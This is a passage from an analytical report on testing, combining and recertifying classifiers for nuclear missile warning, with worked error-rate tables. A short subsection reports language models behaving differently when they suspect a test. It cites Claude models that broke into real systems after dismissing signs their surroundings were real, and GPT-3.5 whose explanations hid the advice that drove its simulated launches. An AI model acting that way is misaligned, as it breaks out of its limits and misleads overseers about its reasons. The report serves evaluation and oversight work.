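A hidden label keeps the exercise a surprise, but it also introduces a new risk. A fault could attach the label to a real report, and the machines would then discard a genuine warning. Engineers would have to test the labelling system as thoroughly as the classifier.

The breast-scan experiment used a form of the supervisor safeguard. Radiologists could read an added scan as they would any other, but if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality in it, the researchers told them that the case was not real. This worked because a scan can wait for hours or days. A warning crew has only a minute or two to report, and if the person who should stop a drill report is away from the desk, it goes out as a real alarm.

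The risk of a false alarm also rises with the number of live exercises. If safeguards fail in one live exercise in 1,000 and each failure causes a false alarm, monthly exercises would cause one about every 83 years, and daily exercises about every three years.

Frequent surprise tests would also give a crew more reason to doubt an alarm. In the earlier illustration, an alarm had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If the crew also faced one unannounced artificial attack a month, that chance would fall to about 1 in 35,000. A sensible officer would then assume that any attack on the screen was a test, which would raise the miss rate that the tests were meant to measure. Evaluators can limit this effect by testing rarely and by suspending all surprise tests in a crisis, provided the crew knows about the suspension.

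Ordinary classification software responds the same way whether or not a test is announced, so evaluators can test it thousands of times on a separate copy and miss mainly the effects of the live connections. The compromise is more serious for crews, who can anticipate an exercise. Nuño and Standley describe nuclear exercises that planners script months ahead, with politics deteriorating step by step until the expected nuclear exchange. Surprise drills exist, but many crews treat them as an obligation of the job. Nuño and Standley want a red team to stage unscripted surprise strikes and cyber-attacks, though they concede that this is hard to do across such a large system. Such drills would provide better evidence about a sudden attack, but they would also need the strongest protection against another false alert like the one in Hawaii.

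### Language models that suspect a test

A language model used as a decision aid can be tested on a separate copy, as the classifier can, but like the crew it can respond to signs that a scenario is artificial, such as an invented place name, a tidy sequence of events or a mention of an exercise. If those signs make it more cautious, its test results will not predict its behaviour in service.

A model may mistake a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In attack warning, the same mistake could lead a model to dismiss a real attack as a drill.

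Asking the model for its reasons may not reveal what influenced its decision. The experimenter also gave the crises from the 113-person survey to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched a strike in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice in its explanation and instead described the indicators as alarming, although the same indicators had led to no launches without the advice.

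Evaluators can check whether signs of a test change the model's answers by giving it the same sensor data with and without those signs. They can also remove names, dates and wording that would not appear in service. However, a simulated attack is itself a strong sign of a test, because no nuclear missile attack has ever occurred and every attack the model has seen in this role was artificial.

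## Limiting the classifier's role while its miss rate is unproven

None of the substitutes for real attacks can establish how often a classifier would miss one. But officials can limit the harm a miss would do, because that depends on how engineers connect the classifier to the rest of the network. If the classifier misses some kinds of attack, it will do far less damage if it can only add alerts than if it can cancel them.

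### Either detector, or both

Take an existing detector that misses a share m₁ of attacks and raises a false alarm in a share f₁ of non-attack cases. Engineers add a new classifier with rates m₂ and f₂. Under an *either-or* rule, an alert goes out if either one reports an attack. Under a *both-must-agree* rule, it goes out only if they both do. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

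| | Either-or | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | m₁ × m₂ | m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ |
| False alarm rate | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

For example, suppose the existing detector misses 5% of attacks, and it and the new classifier each raise a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. If their false alarms are independent, a rule that issues a warning when either one detects an attack gives false alarms on about two quiet days in 1,000, while a rule that requires both to agree gives them on one in a million. The combined miss rate depends on the new classifier's miss rate, which nobody knows.

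| New classifier's miss rate | Combined miss rate, either-or | Combined miss rate, both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 5.95% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% |

Under the either-or rule, the system misses at most the 5% of attacks it missed before, even if the new classifier detects nothing. If both must agree, 5% becomes the minimum, and the system could miss every attack.

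Officials can therefore approve an either-or connection without evidence about the new classifier's miss rate. Engineers can also measure in advance how many false alarms the connection would add, though only in peacetime conditions. They would run the classifier silently beside the existing detector for a year and count the days on which it alone would have raised an alarm.

The guarantee covers alerts, but not how people respond to them. In their War on the Rocks article, Nuño and Standley warn that an enemy could deliberately cause false alarms, which would make operators reluctant to declare an emergency. Managers might also raise the existing detector's threshold to bring the total number of false alarms back down, or retire the detector as redundant, which would leave the system with the new classifier's miss rate. The guarantee holds only while the existing detector's software and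 threshold stay the same and a crew acts on its reports.

### Software that argues for a false alarm

Letting a classifier suppress alerts amounts to requiring both systems to agree, because an alert then goes out only if the existing detector raises it and the classifier lets it through. Service records can show how many false alarms the classifier would suppress, but not how many warnings of a real attack it would suppress, because no attack has occurred.

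*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates the chance that a tracked object is a missile from its shape and from how fast and how high it is flying. Its mistakes may do little harm if it only sorts tracks so that crews see the most likely missiles first, but if it deletes tracks, every real missile it deletes is a miss. Evaluators can measure how often it rejects missiles that have flown in tests and wars, but not how often it would reject a type that has never flown.

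Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for sensor readings that indicate a fault. Both could prevent false alarms. But a new missile might match no known signature, and jamming or damage at the start of an attack might look like a faulty sensor, so neither a failed match nor an apparent fault should be enough to cancel an alert.

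In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes software that could support restraint by giving decision-makers evidence that an alert is false. He argues that the warning network already processes data so quickly that AI would bring only small gains in speed, and that decision-makers also fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. People have made the case for restraint before. During the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and the American general Leonard Perroots recommended against raising US readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

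Sankaran would train the algorithm on past false alerts and warning failures. For nuclear attacks, these records contain no true alerts, so a program that called every alert false would get a perfect score on them. That program would also do well in service, where almost every alarm is false because attacks are so rare, and would fail only in an attack.

Sankaran's algorithm would advise, not veto, but advice that people follow some of the time acts as a partial veto. If they follow it in a share a of cases, the miss rate is

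m₁ + a × (1 − m₁) × m₂

If a warning system already misses 5% of attacks, adding a classifier that wrongly advises people to reject 20% of true alerts would raise the miss rate to 24% if they always took the advice and to 14.5% if they took it half the time.

### Shared errors

The formulas in the first table assume that the two detectors' errors are independent. Without that assumption, evaluators also need s, the share of attacks that both detectors miss, and g, the share of non-attack cases in which both raise a false alarm.

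| | Either-or | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | s | m₁ + m₂ − s |
| False alarm rate | f₁ + f₂ − g | g |

If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks independently, the share that both miss, s, is 0.25%. Suppose each still misses 5%, but 4% of attacks have an exhaust too dim for either to detect. If their remaining misses are independent, s rises to about 4%. The either-or rule then misses 16 times as many attacks as the independent formula predicts, though still no more than one detector alone. The both-must-agree rule misses 6% instead of the predicted 9.75%, because the two detectors now miss many of the same attacks.

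Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If each detector raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a tenth of those days have a cause that affects both, such as a faulty computer, g rises from one day in a million to about one in 10,000. The both-must-agree rule then gives about 100 times as many false alarms as it would if the detectors' false alarms were independent, while the either-or rule gives slightly fewer.

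Evaluators can estimate g from the operational record, but only slowly. Ten years without a joint false alarm would put an upper bound on g of about one day in 1,200, hardly better than the rate of a single detector. The record contains no information about s. The claim that two detectors together miss only 0.25% of attacks therefore depends on an assumption about s, while the claim that they miss no more than 5% does not.

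### Confirmation by satellite and radar

Dual phenomenology requires two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to agree. This is meant to make shared false alarms rare. The sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 produced no radar echo. The falling rocket body that the Oregon radar reported in 1979 had no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

Two matching reports are weaker confirmation if they come from the same kind of sensor. The 2011 US instruction calls for "stereo" coverage in regional warning, in which two infrared satellites see the same area from different angles. This helps to locate a missile, but a dim exhaust looks dim from both angles. According to Hayes, the regional and strategic warning networks also share infrared satellites and a control station, so a single fault there could cause the same error in both networks' reports.

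The rule makes misses more likely. If the satellite side misses 2% of attacks and the radar side independently misses 5%, 6.9% of attacks will lack confirmation. Gaps in coverage increase that share. The instruction rates infrared or radar coverage "green" if it extends to at least 75% of the threat area, so both systems could be green while only half the area had dual coverage.

The American network lessens this drawback by not requiring agreement for every step. A satellite report alone can bring officers into a conference, where they can check other sources while they wait for the radars. Easily reversible steps can follow something close to an either-or rule, while steps that could lead to a nuclear launch can follow a stricter one.

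The same reasoning suggests running a new satellite classifier beside the existing satellite software instead of replacing it. If the classifier replaces the software, the share of attacks that go unconfirmed could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. If both run, an alarm from either one counts, and the radars still have to confirm it, the share stays between 5% and 6.9%. If the classifier, the existing software and the radars each raise false alarms on one day in 1,000, and their errors are independent, confirmed false alarms would rise from one day in a million to two, a small and known increase in exchange for a possible reduction in misses.

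### How fusion removes the second opinion

Dual phenomenology needs one judgement from satellite data and a separate one from radar data. *Fusion* combines the data first and then makes a single judgement, which can be more accurate.

In a simple model, one sensor detects radar echoes and the other detects missile exhaust. Each sensor's score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 on a quiet day and on 5 in an attack, and the noise in the two scores is independent. Engineers will accept one false alarm in a million cases. If the system requires both scores to pass 3.09, it meets that limit but misses 5.5% of attacks. If it instead requires the two scores to add up to at least 6.72, it has the same false alarm rate but misses only 1.0%, because a strong radar echo can make up for a faint exhaust signal.

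But adding the scores means that a very strong signal from one sensor can trigger an alarm even when the other detects nothing. If sunlight on clouds gives the satellite a score of 8 and the radar score is only noise, the total will exceed 6.72 about 90% of the time. Under the both-must-agree rule, this glare would cause an alarm only if radar noise also exceeded 3.09, a one-in-1,000 chance. The one-in-a-million figure for the fused system was correct for ordinary noise but did not account for glare.

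A learned model can make this problem harder to see. If all the simulated missiles in its training data have bright exhausts, the model may depend on the satellite and give the radar almost no weight. An error in the threat model can also distort how the learned model interprets both sensors at once. An operator who sees only a confidence score of 97% can't tell whether two sensors agreed or one gave an extreme reading.

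DIU's request for tools that combine sensor data requires *data provenance*, a record of the sources behind each result. That record could show that the model received radar data, but not whether the data supported the result. Engineers could test this by replacing the radar input with data from a quiet day and running the model again. If it still reports an attack, the result did not depend on the radar data. A stronger safeguard is to keep a separate model for each sensor, preferably trained by different teams on different data, and to use the combined result only as extra information.

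In their analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Richter and Tom argue that China's military is moving away from this kind of separation. China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require them to agree, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably doesn't. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and contains very little about false alarms. The director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. The Chinese research on fusion also supports their view.

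Richter and Tom also set out the engineers' case for sensor fusion, which reduces the effect of noise or error in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and can speed up detection. These advantages would matter to a country with a smaller nuclear force that fears losing it in a first strike. Dual phenomenology gives up some of them to get a second, physically distinct identification of the missile. With only minutes to decide, operators might prefer a high-confidence fused result to waiting for two separate ones.

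The evidence about China's actual rules is indirect. Technical papers describe what engineers study, which may differ from what commanders require before a launch, and Richter and Tom accept that China could fuse data and still require dual phenomenology. Chinese experts have also discussed the danger of false alarms, and one cited those of 1980 and 1983 in the military's newspaper in 2021 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom would be more confident that China requires dual phenomenology if fused results had only an advisory role, or if China used "dual algorithms", with a separate assessment for each type of sensor. They found few signs of either, but a state might well keep these procedures secret.

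### Should AI have a role in warning at all?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to save time and reduce errors. Tamburrini (2023) reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization* that the US National Security Commission on AI recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. Messmer argues that AI can find patterns faster than people and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

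However, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Time saved in analysis would not help a President who had to spend it reading more reports, or whose adversary was also moving faster.

The time saved also has a physical limit. Better software could speed up the satellite report and perhaps shorten the conferences, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. To save much more time, leaders would have to act on the satellite report alone and give up the radar's protection against false alarms.

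Others would keep AI out of warning judgements. Messmer sees benefits in AI but also gives reasons for this view, namely that people can't easily see how a neural network reached its answer and may lack the time or information to challenge it. She notes that the Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite having human operators.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN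 relied on four anonymous sources. The case shows that a false AI-assisted assessment can get far enough through a military organisation that forces begin to act on it. It is weaker evidence of the error rate of a classifier that looks for missile exhaust, because that is a very different kind of software.

Nobody has measured how often hand-written software or human crews would miss a nuclear attack, so excluding AI would still leave the miss rate unknown. Crews also have weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Nuño and Standley imagine an enemy persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. A classifier that could add alerts but not cancel them might counter such deception, but a ban on AI would rule out this use along with the riskier ones.

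A narrower ban would let software detect launches but leave people to judge whether they are an attack. Agahi points out that this judgement depends on political and military context that AI may lack. But this boundary is hard to maintain because people can only judge the launches that the software shows them. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but didn't rule out its use in the warnings that inform those decisions. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI is already being integrated without adequate safeguards, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

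### Deciding under attack

Falcone and colleagues would change the decision that follows a warning. The United States adopted its *launch-under-attack* posture in 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy its land-based missiles and command posts before it could respond. The posture lets the President launch before the incoming warheads land, and so creates a reason to act before anyone can prove the warning is true.

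Their alternative, *decide under attack*, comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the President could order all or part of the nuclear force to carry out a delayed strike, and would cancel the order if the warning proved false. If the attack was confirmed, perhaps by more sensors or by the first warheads landing, the strike could go ahead even if the President had died or lost contact with the forces.

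The main objection is that delay could weaken deterrence. An attacker who expects the United States to launch on warning has little to gain by aiming at missile silos that may soon be empty. If the United States is known to wait, the attacker can hope to destroy many missiles on the ground, along with the communications needed to order a response. The President's order might then reach too few weapons.

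Falcone and colleagues reply that enough weapons would survive. They cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a first strike. Many Russian silos would be empty by then, so the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack. They also argue that a delayed response would deter an enemy who hoped to paralyse the President with cyber-attacks and conflicting data, since the President could order it without first resolving the confusion.

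That reply is persuasive for a Russian attack if the simulations are right, but it is weaker if the United States must also keep enough weapons to deter China afterwards. It also depends on communications still working after nuclear explosions.

The delayed order creates a new danger, because a cancellation might not get through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack across several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They expect other channels to remain open, since no warheads would have landed. Engineers would still have to make the cancellation at least as reliable as the order, because the strike would go ahead if every channel failed.

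The proposal would make a warning classifier's false alarms much less dangerous. It would help less with misses, because the President gives the delayed order only after a warning. If the classifier and the other sensors missed an attack, no order would be in place when the first warheads landed, and the bombers would still be on the ground. The United States could then respond only if enough weapons survived, along with someone with the authority and communications to use them.

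## Renewing the certificate after a change

Even a classifier that can only add alerts needs a new certificate when its software, its sensors or the missiles it faces change. The United States regularly upgrades its warning radars and ground stations and tests them afterwards. It often publishes a test's date and who ran it, but very little about the results.

### Upgrade tests without published results

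According to DOT&E, the Space Force's training and testing command tested all five of its upgraded early-warning radars between October 2023 and May 2024, after a software change known as 22-1. In April and May 2025 it retested the radar at Clear, Alaska, this time through modelling and simulation. Engineers had just added Advanced Object Classification (AOC), software that sorts the objects a radar tracks while a missile coasts through space. DOT&E approved both test plans but observed neither test, and its public reports include no results for either. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the upgraded radar classified objects correctly or whether anyone had accredited the simulation.

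*US to Upgrade Homeland Missile Defense Radars Against Advanced Threats*, from The Defense Post, says AOC uses machine learning, but the passages it quotes from a Missile Defense Agency notice mention only algorithms. The agency wants the next version, AOC 1.1, to keep its classification data in a separate file that the government can change without recompiling the program or going back to the developer. That would allow a quick response to a new missile, but the radar could also start classifying objects differently while the program's version number stayed the same. A certificate should therefore name the versions of both the program and the data file.

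Commands often accept new equipment after a short trial in service. In 2019 testers completed the first operational test of new computers for the radar at Beale, California, and the Air Force accepted the upgrade after another 30 days, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Missile warning radars see modern equipment installed*. The newer Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear finished its trial on 4 December 2025, and the Space Force accepted it the same day, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance*. Such trials can expose crashes and lost data. But a radar that raised no false alarms in 30 days could still have a false alarm rate as high as about one day in ten, and a trial without an attack can't measure how often the radar would miss one.

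The best-documented case is S2E2, the mobile ground station for the infrared satellites. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Space Force finished testing it in December 2024 while DOT&E observed. DOT&E delivered a classified assessment in March 2025, and the Space Force accepted the station in April. In July, DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme because the initial testing was complete. This leaves open who outside the Space Force will check later software updates, though ending oversight would be reasonable if the equipment never changed.

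War can force updates faster than testers can examine them. The Missile Defense Agency has changed the software and hardware of THAAD, a system that shoots down missiles, in response to real events. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, says these updates "should undergo appropriate operational testing". THAAD last fired an interceptor in a flight test in fiscal 2019, and the next such test is due in fiscal 2027. The agency cancelled one in between because the same events that prompted the changes had tied up units and equipment.

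Warning software could need updates similar to THAAD's after a regional war, although THAAD is not an attack-warning system. Engineers who adjusted a classifier to recognise Iranian missiles better might make it worse at recognising Russian ones, and the next Iranian raid would not reveal the mistake.

DOT&E reported 26 evaluations across all kinds of weapons in fiscal 2025. It judged testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason testing fell short was that the system tested differed from the one in the field, which is an easy mistake to make with a classifier that changes often.

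### What each change invalidates

| Change | Evidence that evaluators can keep | Evidence that they have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Recorded sensor data, artificial attacks and simulators | Scores and error rates from the old version |
| New sensor | Descriptions of the missiles themselves, and recordings from sensors still in use | Recorded backgrounds, the sensor model, and error rates for data from the new sensor |
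| New adversary missile | The peacetime false alarm rate, and results for older missiles | Any overall miss rate, and the threat model's list of missiles |

A software change is the easiest to handle, because the old inputs are still valid. Engineers can run ten years of recorded data through the new version and count its false alarms. They first have to check that developers did not train the new version on those recordings as examples of "no attack". If it was trained on them, a low count would be little evidence that it will raise few false alarms on new data.

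A new missile changes neither the software nor the daily data. If it differs from older missiles only in brightness, evaluators can read its estimated miss rate from the existing detection-efficiency curve. If its engine also burns for a shorter time, they need new artificial attacks. The first test flight within view of the satellites will show whether the intelligence estimate of the missile was right. A certificate that lists the missiles it covers will exclude a new one until evaluators have done this work.

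When several changes arrive together, evaluators can add them to the test one at a time. They can run the new software on data from the old sensor, then on data from the new sensor, and add the new missile last. If the miss rate jumps, they will know which change caused it.

Removing a sensor is also a change. In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, which it had used in an exercise earlier that month. The US military launched 23 of these satellites between 1970 and 2007, according to Albon. Nobody has published how much the warning software still relied on the last two. If a classifier used their data, that input would now be blank, and tests of the classifier with all its inputs would no longer apply.

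Engineers could still use the old satellites' recordings of launches to check simulated missiles, because the recordings show how long an engine burned and how its brightness rose and fell. But they would have to allow for the old sensor's blur and noise. They could not use the recordings as backgrounds for testing the software on a new satellite, because it has different faults and may view the Earth from a different orbit.

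The next generation of missile-warning satellites will include hundreds of satellites from several companies. An internal Air Force document warned of a "high probability of discovering mission-critical defects only after satellites are on-orbit", according to News Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. Engineers building a sensor model before launch would not know to include such defects, so the first certificate for a new type of satellite should be provisional until engineers have recorded data from orbit.

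In a large fleet, a satellite may join or leave every month. Officials can't run a full recertification each time, but they could certify the software for any satellite whose measured noise, sensitivity and pointing accuracy fall within limits the evaluators have tested.

The Space Force also plans to overhaul all five early-warning radars and several others, from antennas to data processors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World*. Evaluators would benefit if the radar and satellite work did not overlap, because they can use a well-understood radar to find launches that a new satellite missed. That is much harder if the radar has just been overhauled too.

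### Running the old and new versions side by side

Before switching to a new version, engineers can run it silently beside the old one and study the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose the two versions process 300 real launches in a month and give different answers for 12. Analysts investigate those 12 and find that the new version was right in nine cases and the old version in three. The new version therefore made six fewer errors, however many errors the two shared. The analysts learned this by checking only 12 launches, but they learned nothing about launches that both versions got wrong.

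Live data contain no attacks, so engineers also insert the same artificial attacks into a copy of the data for each version. Here are invented results for 3,000 independent attacks:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version detects** | 2,950 | 5 |
| **Old version misses** | 25 | 20 |

The old version missed 45 attacks (1.5%) and the new one missed 25 (0.8%). The difference is 0.67 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18. If engineers had tested the two versions on separate sets of attacks, they would have needed about 6,900 attacks per version for the same precision. Testing both on the same attacks requires fewer because an unusually hard or easy set affects both versions alike.

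The five attacks that only the new version missed deserve more attention than the 25 that only it detected, because an adversary who learned of a new weakness could exploit it. If all five were launches at dawn from one region, engineers should generate several hundred more like them. They might find that the new version misses 40% of such launches, even though its average miss rate is only 0.8%.

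The engineers found the 20 shared misses only because they had inserted those attacks themselves. If both versions learned from the same mistaken threat model, they may agree on every test and both miss a real missile. A silent trial also leaves out the effects of acting on the new version's reports, such as pointing a radar at a suspected launch.

### How a scenario bank wears out

A scenario bank becomes less useful each time developers learn how their software performed on it. Suppose the bank contains 299 independent attacks, and a version passes only if it detects them all. A version that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing. But if developers submit ten such versions, and each misses different attacks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

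Evaluators can correct for this by making the bank larger. With 528 attacks, each version would have only a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that any of ten versions passes would be at most 5%. This works if developers hear only "pass" or "fail", because they then can't tailor the next version to the particular attacks in the bank.

The correction fails if evaluators give developers the missed attacks. Suppose a version misses 10% of attacks, including 30 in the bank. Developers fix those 30 misses, and the same changes also fix half of the misses on other attacks. The new version detects every attack in the bank, which would normally put the upper bound on its miss rate at 1%, but its true miss rate is 5%.

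*The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, describes a way to safely reuse a *holdout*, a set of test examples that developers never see. When developers ask how a version performs, a program compares the version's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result, which the developers could have calculated themselves. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The program can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers before the evaluators need a new holdout.

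For a given accuracy, the required size of the holdout grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number of questions that use up the budget. Doubling the budget therefore requires about 1.4 times as many examples. If developers saw the exact results each time, they could tune to the holdout far sooner.

The method needs a large holdout. In a bank equivalent to only 40 independent trials, a single attack changes the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the noise the method adds would make a rate of 1% impossible to measure. The method also guards only against tuning to the stored examples. If every attack in the bank has the wrong burn time, its result will be wrong too.

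If the bank of test attacks is small, evaluators can use each sealed set for one decision and then give it to the developers for training. A separate team writes the next set. This is expensive, but the developers get useful examples, and the next renewal still tests the classifier on attacks they have not seen.

### A worked recertification

In this invented example, a command wants to replace version 6 of a learned satellite classifier with version 7. The classifier runs beside an older, hand-written detector. Since the last renewal, one of the four satellites supplying the data has been replaced by a new model, and an adversary has displayed a new missile that has not yet flown.

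The officials first decide that version 7 may add alerts but not cancel any, because nobody can show how often it would miss a real attack. The evaluators then freeze the software, its data file and its threshold, and run it silently for 180 days on data from all four satellites. A separate team writes 473 new attack scenarios, each from its own template, and the test plan allows version 7 to miss at most one.

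Version 7 detects eight attacks that version 6 misses, but it misses one that version 6 detects, a launch beside a sunlit cloud. Engineers generate 60 more launches beside sunlit clouds. Version 7 misses six of them, but the hand-written detector catches all 60. The team records the weakness rather than repairing version 7, because a repair would mean starting the tests again.

| Claim | Evidence | Bound at 95% confidence | Remaining doubt |
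|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 cannot block the hand-written detector's alerts | 299 artificial attacks with version 7 switched off, overloaded or reporting nothing; every alert went out | At most 1% blocked | Someone may later change the connections |
| It adds few false alarms | One in 180 days of live data | At most one every 38 days | The trial took place in peacetime |
| It detects known missiles | 473 inserted attacks, one miss | At most 1% of such attacks missed | The simulated missiles may be wrong |
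| It works after losing one satellite | 59 inserted attacks with one satellite's data removed, no misses | At most 5% missed | Jamming might also corrupt the remaining data |
| Crews pass on its alerts | 24 crews in an announced exercise, none dismissed an alert | At most 12% dismissed | Crews may be more sceptical on an ordinary shift |
| It detects the new missile | Intelligence estimates and the detection-efficiency curve | None; estimates run from 2% to 45% missed | Nobody has measured the missile's exhaust |
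| It recognises a nuclear attack | None | None | Everything |

The third row needs an allowance for errors in the threat model. After comparing recorded launches with simulated copies, analysts judge that the distance between real and simulated attacks is at most 0.05. This raises the bound from 1% to 6%. The added five percentage points come from expert judgement, so more trials would not reduce them.

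The table also contains five separate bounds, each from a method that can be wrong up to one time in 20. The chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 25%. To have 95% confidence in all five together, the evaluators would need 99% confidence in each. The first row alone would then take 459 trials instead of 299. The officials accept the weaker standard because the role is so limited, and issue this certificate:

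| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | Version 7, with the data file and threshold used in the tests, on the four satellites in service on 1 December 2026 |
| Role | Adds launch alerts to those of the hand-written detector. It may not cancel, delay or rank alerts, or replace confirmation by radar |
| Not covered | Detection of the new missile, and any judgement that launches form a nuclear attack |
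| Known weakness | Launches beside sunlit clouds |
| Conditions | The hand-written detector stays on at its present threshold. Nobody retrains version 7 or edits its data file. Version 6 stays installed in case crews have to return to it |
| Review before expiry | When a satellite joins or leaves, when the new missile first flies, or after four added false alarms in 30 days |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |

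The limit of four false alarms follows from the second row. At the highest false-alarm rate the bound allows, four or more would occur in a given 30-day period only about 1% of the time, so that many would suggest that something had changed.

The certificate has an expiry date because some changes go unnoticed. If analysts expect an unnoticed change that matters about once every five years, the chance of at least one is 18% within a year and 45% within three. Yearly renewal limits how long the command would rely on outdated evidence, provided each renewal reassesses the threat rather than only rerunning the old tests.

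Refusing the certificate would also have carried a risk, because version 6 would have stayed in service. It had missed eight of the 473 attacks, and nobody had certified it with the new satellite.

### Who can judge the evidence

The command that uses a system and the company that built it both have reasons to want it approved. Space Force testers ran the upgrade tests on their own service's radars. Belonging to the service gives them access and expertise, but someone outside it should also be able to question their work. DOT&E does this for many American weapons and reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress.

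The U.S. Code's *Testing and assessment of missile defense systems prior to production and deployment* requires DOT&E to assess new or substantially upgraded interceptors and weapon systems before the military deploys them. It does not mention warning sensors or their software. DOT&E can still oversee these, as it did with S2E2, but it has to add them to its oversight list.

That list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. Some programmes left because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The office shrank faster than the list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

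The area covering space and strategic weapons fell from 14 posts to three and then rose to nine, so it fared better than most areas. But the number of posts is only a rough measure of expertise. Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, for programmes outside their specialities, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and had less secure space for classified work. These changes matter for recertification because it depends on old test results and secret threat models.

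GAO's June 2026 findings concern a risk. Military Times pointed out that the auditors did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. Such a fault would be hard to find so soon, and even harder to find in a warning classifier, because its misses would not appear until an attack.

Hegseth wrote in his memo that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save $300 million a year. He later gave a broader reason in a speech about buying weapons faster: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept that more products might disappoint so that troops did not have to keep using outdated ones while they waited.

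This argument is somewhat persuasive for warning software. Suppose the current classifier misses 50% of a new type of missile and 1% of older types. An update is expected to miss 5% of the new type and 1% of the older ones, but without further testing there is a 10% chance that a fault makes it miss everything.

| Choice | New missile missed, on average | Older missiles missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
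| Keep the current version during testing | 50% | 1% |
| Replace it with the update now | 14.5% | 10.9% |
| Run both now, and alert if either reports an attack | At most 9.5% | At most 1% |

Replacing the current version at once would improve warning of the new missile but seriously worsen warning of the others. Running both versions would be better than replacing the current one or keeping it alone, though it would produce more false alarms. The case for moving quickly is therefore stronger when new software only adds alerts than when it replaces or overrules something that already works.

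Approval can be faster without weaker scrutiny. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers when programmes plan their purchases, so that problems surface earlier. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its work, but according to the letter, the Pentagon was not doing so.

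Outsiders have less information since the Pentagon took DOT&E's public reports off the office's website, a step it called "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The watchdog group POGO found in mid-August that the files were still on the server without links, and republished them. Detailed miss rates could help an adversary, which is a good reason to keep them secret. The reports' general findings, such as that a threat model lacked accreditation, reveal less and let Congress and the public ask whether anyone has fixed the problem.

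An independent reviewer could check most of the invented certificate quickly. Within a few days, engineers could confirm that version 7 cannot block an alert, and could rerun the 473 attacks on the frozen software. Checking the allowance of five percentage points for errors in the threat model would take much longer, because the reviewer would need access to the intelligence behind it and enough knowledge of missiles to challenge the analysts.
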